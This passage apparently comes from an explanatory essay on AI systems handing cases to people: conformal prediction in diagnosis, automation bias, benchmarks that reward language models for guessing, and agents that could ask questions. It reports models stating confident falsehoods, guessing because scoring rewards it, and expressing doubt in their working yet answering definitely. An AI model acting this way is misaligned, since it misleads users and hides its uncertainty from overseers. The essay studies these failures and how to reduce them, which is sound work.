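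If both diagnoses stay on the list, the case is ambiguous. If neither does, the image doesn't fit any diagnosis well, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat as a sign of novelty. Either way, the system hands the image to a doctor. But the method is only as good as its measure of strangeness. With the simple measure above, the brown paint would count as an extremely typical cancer, because the model gives cancer a very high probability. A measure based on distance from past images would work better.

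The method guarantees that the true diagnosis is on the list 95 percent of the time, but more than 5 percent of the system's own answers can still be wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, 390 get a list with both diagnoses, 10 get an empty list and 600 get a list with just one. The lists with both diagnoses always include the true one, so if the method makes the 50 errors it allows, 10 are the empty lists and the other 40 are wrong answers among the 600. The error rate for patients who get a single diagnosis is therefore 40/600, or 6.7 percent. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used various formulas for this rate, none of them right for their setting.

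All of this assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A hospital that replaces its scanner breaks this assumption, because all the images from the new scanner come at the end. Some newer methods keep adjusting to such changes, but they generally need the true diagnoses to become available later, so they help less with the first images from the new scanner than with later ones.

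Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across patients. If one case in 1,000 is unusual and the system gets every such case wrong, its error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so it can meet a 95 percent guarantee while failing on every case that needs common sense.

### The doctor who receives the case

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a randomised trial cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), incorrect advice from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite their 20 hours of training about AI. CoDoC largely avoids this bias because the doctor reads a case without seeing the model's output. In MASAI the radiologists saw the software's score, and the results suggest that it helped them more than it misled them.

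The doctor's diagnosis can also influence the machine's. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, it listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. A second opinion of this kind is worth much less than it seems. Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors write down their own judgement before they see the machine's.

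The information a doctor receives along with a case also matters, as it probably did for the remote assistant who misjudged the school bus. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) extend the theory so that a system chooses both who gets a case and what extra information to send. In their model, someone who would do worse than a colleague on the case alone can become the best choice when given the right extra information. A hospital could, for example, send a radiologist the patient's older scans along with the image.

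It is also uncertain how much work CoDoC saves. It reduced readings by two-thirds, but the model handled the easy cases. If each remaining case takes twice as long as an average one, doctors save only a third of their time. They would also see far fewer ordinary mammograms. Like Klein's fire lieutenant, radiologists may need experience of many ordinary cases to notice an odd one. CoDoC's tests couldn't have shown such a loss of skill because they used readings from doctors who still saw every case.

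Handing over also achieves little if the doctor and the model fail on the same patients. Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital measure this before it starts using a language model, and the method would work equally well for images. Doctors and the model diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital sorts the results into four groups. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the numbers are:

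| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The doctor is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or about 0.7 percent of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many, so they tend to fail on the same patients. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number, which would rule this one out.

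That seems too strict. The doctor in this example would still correct 60 of the model's 75 errors if those cases reached the doctor. If the doctor's errors were unrelated to the model's, the doctor would correct about 68. The overlap therefore leaves about eight more patients with a wrong diagnosis, while a handover rule that failed to flag the model's confident mistakes could leave many more.

The real overlap may be larger or smaller than this. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which the tumours that radiologists found hard to diagnose were also hard for AI. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed from language models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. That comparison favours passing a difficult case to a person rather than to a second model.

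Measuring how much a doctor's and a model's errors overlap takes many cases. Under the suggested rule, a doctor and model with unrelated errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000, because the estimates are imprecise. The overlap is even harder to measure for strange cases. If they make up one case in 1,000, a hospital would have to establish the correct diagnosis for 10,000 patients to find about ten of them.

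## Language models that should decline to answer or ask

A language model can hand over a case by writing that it doesn't know or by asking for a missing detail, while an image model needs extra software to do so. But the language model has to do this when it would otherwise answer wrongly, and much of the training and testing of these models rewards them for answering anyway.

### Why models guess

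In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of a model's development.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Writers mention the capital of France often, so models rarely get it wrong. An obscure person's birthday may appear only once, and other people's birthdays don't help to predict it. But sentences about birthdays nearly always contain a date, so a model that predicts text well will supply one, even for someone whose birthday it has never seen.

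Kalai and colleagues prove that, after this first stage, the share of such facts a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that if a fifth of the entries in a sample occur only once, about a fifth of further entries will probably be new. The result holds even if the training data contain no errors. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

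In the second stage, developers train the model to be helpful and accurate, and they could also teach it to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing, so a model scores higher by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only a little.

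*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked o4-mini, the worse model for nearly any practical purpose.

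Better models won't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model can't work out the answer to some questions, because the information isn't available or the question is ambiguous. On those questions, a test that scores only accuracy will always favour a guess over declining to answer.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The average score for answering is then:

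p − (1 − p)L

Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when p is above a threshold t, because the average score is then zero when p equals t, positive above it and negative below it.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, evidently by mistake, since its own formula gives 3. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70 percent sure would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for declining.

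Examiners have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz, or when a mistake would do little harm, as with the meaning of an acronym, but hold back when a mistake could kill someone, as with the weight limit for a lift. The researchers also want to put these instructions into the benchmarks developers already compete on, because separate tests of hallucination have attracted little attention.

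The 2026 *Nature* paper tests whether such scoring would change which techniques developers adopt. The researchers tried a simple precaution on four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention any penalty. The shares of wrong answers follow from the paper's reported scores.

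| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the precaution | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The precaution removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

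The models also badly misjudged how likely they were to be right. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent, but a negative score means that less than 75 percent of a model's answers were right.

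A penalty therefore gives developers a reason to make a model's confidence more accurate, but not a method for doing so. It also depends on someone choosing the right threshold, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state one when they ask a chatbot something.

### AA-Omniscience

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs the best-known test that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, including law, medicine and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources. They test specialist facts, such as the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search the web. They are told that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

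Another language model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The "hallucination rate" is:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and five wrong, and declines the other five, its hallucination rate is 50 percent. A model that gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and declines 40, also has a rate of 50 percent, but it gives eight times as many wrong answers.

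In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

Leading developers have evidently made very different choices, or had very different success, in training their models to decline.

A model can get a low rate by declining often. One that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, and in 2025 it would have ranked fourth of 36 models on net score. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 percent that year, but it answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate at one point in 2026 was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1 percent. Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable, but it isn't among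 the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are closer, with net scores of 48 and 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. These scores and the models' hallucination rates imply that, out of 100 questions, Claude gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, while Gemini gets about 59 right and five wrong. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who can check the answers quickly might prefer Claude for its extra six or seven right ones.

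Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate could still be useful if it can look things up, because it would search when it needed to. It would then be handing the question over to a database, much as other systems hand cases over to a doctor.

Developers can also reduce guessing without losing right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate of guessing at maximum effort had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. But the rate was 59 percent for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that progress doesn't continue automatically from one version to the next.

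### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model recognises when it lacks a fact an expert could supply. In other cases, the question lacks a fact needed to answer it. If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, the model should ask what the dog weighs.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false assumption or depend on personal taste. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out necessary information or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers counted a response as abstention if it declined, expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable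 questions on which a model abstained.

The models did well on questions with no known answer and poorly on most others. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, some models almost never abstained. Size made hardly any difference in Meta's Llama 3.1, whose versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters performed about equally well on average. More knowledge helps a model answer questions, but it evidently doesn't help it detect when a question is missing information.

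To test models on mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. For example, if a problem described Maria's shopping and then asked how much she spent, the model would see only the question. Models trained on step-by-step reasoning often made up the missing facts and calculated an answer from them.

Kirichenko and colleagues' most surprising finding came from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models developers had built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less often on average, even in mathematics and science, where their training had improved their accuracy. With more room to reason, one of them solved more answerable problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often.

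Two models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for a general claim, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. But the claim is also supported by an experiment on Tülu, a family of models whose developers published versions from each step of training. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from examples and from people's preferences. It worsened in the last step, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

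This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument and is arguably better evidence for it than the leaderboards are, because a reward in training changes a model directly, while a leaderboard influences it only through its developers' decisions. If every practice problem has an answer and only the right answer earns a reward, a model never benefits from replying that information is missing. Developers could fix this by adding problems that have no answer and rewarding the model for saying so.

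Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, without making them decline many more answerable questions. They doubt it solves the underlying problem. Their measurements are somewhat uncertain because the language model that judged the responses agreed with people only 88 percent of the time.

### Agents that could stop and ask

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by editing files, sending email or buying things. If it guesses wrong, it may do damage before anyone reads its report. But it often works for someone who could answer a question.

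The usual scoring also discourages agents from asking questions. SWE-bench, a popular test of programming agents, checks whether an agent's change to a piece of software passes a set of tests. An agent that stops to ask which of two behaviours the user wants gets the same zero as one that breaks the program. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence thresholds to SWE-bench. That would reward an agent for giving up when it is unsure, but asking a good question is more useful because the agent can finish the job once it has the answer. A test that measures this needs a person or program to answer the agent's questions, and a penalty for each interruption.

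Let p be the chance that the agent has understood the user correctly, H the harm if it hasn't, and c the cost of interrupting. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

(1 − p)H > c

Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel Thursday's booking, but there are two. The agent is 90 percent sure which one the user means. Cancelling the wrong one would take 50 minutes to fix, so going ahead without asking would lose 5 minutes on average. If answering a question would take the user 2 minutes, the agent should ask. Now suppose the agent is just as sure what the user wants, but is only drafting an email that the user will read anyway. A mistake would take 5 minutes to fix, so going ahead would lose half a minute on average, and asking would waste time.

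Asking questions also causes delays, because users don't reply at once. In the invented task below, an agent takes 40 steps. Four of them each carry a 7.5 percent chance of a misunderstanding, and the other 36 each carry about a 0.3 percent chance. The agent waits 20 minutes for the user to answer each question.

| When the agent asks | Questions | Time spent waiting | Chance of at least one misunderstanding |
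|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | None | 34% |
| At every step | 40 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 0% |
| At the four risky steps | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 10% |
| At four steps chosen at random | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 31% |

Four questions remove most of the risk with a tenth of the delay if they are well chosen, but are nearly useless otherwise. An agent could reduce the delay further by asking everything at the start or working on something else while it waits, although some questions arise only once the work is under way.

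The NHS study suggests that asking is often worth some delay, since in many of the cases where the model failed, it needed more information and had no way to ask for it. But asking too often can also cause problems, as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut showed.

A developer might also require an agent to get approval before any action that it can't undo, such as deleting records or sending money. The rule applies however confident the agent is, so it also covers mistakes made with high confidence. But most of the requests will be routine, and someone who has approved 50 harmless deletions may approve the next without reading it, much as Uber's test operator stopped watching the road.

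### Whether confidence reveals common-sense errors

Most of this work on declining to answer concerns missing facts. In the car wash question, and in a request to move sand with an open funnel, the model has the facts it needs but still gives the wrong answer, so it may not register any uncertainty.

Comparing repeated answers detects guesses better than it detects common-sense errors. When a model hasn't learned a birthday, nothing makes it more likely to guess one date than another. If it picked among 365 dates at random, two attempts would agree only once in 365 times, so disagreement would reveal nearly every guess. But a common-sense error usually has a cause that affects every attempt, such as a tendency to recommend walking for short distances. If a model recommends walking to the car wash in 95 percent of its attempts, two attempts will both be wrong in the same way about 90 percent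 of the time.

The experiments broadly fit this explanation. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, declining to answer when two answers disagreed removed about two-thirds of three models' factual errors. But most of the models that failed the car wash question failed it in every run, and a model's probabilities could be just as misleading. On mARC, agreement across runs was at best a partial guide.

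A model can give different wrong answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, but a system that compared the attempts would have detected that they varied. DeepSeek's reasoning model got such questions right by spelling out the word. Whether repeating a question exposes an error therefore depends on whether the wrong answers vary, not just on whether the error is one of fact or reasoning.

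As developers get better at training models to decline, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones the model makes confidently. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, a model would get 100 wrong because it lacks a fact and 10 wrong through a lapse of common sense. A check on its confidence catches 95 of the factual errors and one of the common-sense errors. The total falls from 110 errors to 14, but nine of those 14 are common-sense errors, compared with 10 of the original 110. Users who have learned to trust the model's answers will also be less likely to catch these errors.

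A reasoning model's written working is another possible signal. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but fail to decline when it can't. A second program could read the working and pass such cases to a person. This would suit the models in SaliTrap that noticed a problem but carried on.

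But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstention, they also got more false alarms on questions that had an answer, especially with s1, a model whose developers encourage it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. A program also can't find a doubt that the model never wrote down. It would have missed most of the failures in Jo's car wash experiments, because the model never mentioned that the car had to be there.

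Asking a follow-up question seems more promising than measuring confidence in the first answer. Jo's follow-up question about how the car would get washed nearly always led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to correct itself. After every important recommendation, a system could ask the model a similar question, such as "How exactly will this plan achieve the goal?", and send the case to a person if the model changed its answer. This question doesn't mention the condition the model has overlooked, so a developer could write it without foreseeing the mistake.

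But Jo's question was more pointed than that, and it only followed wrong answers. A fair test would ask the general question after right answers too, because some models might abandon those just as readily. CORE-100's paired scenarios would suit this test. Researchers would count the errors the question exposed and the correct recommendations it overturned, then compare both figures with those for the model's own confidence.
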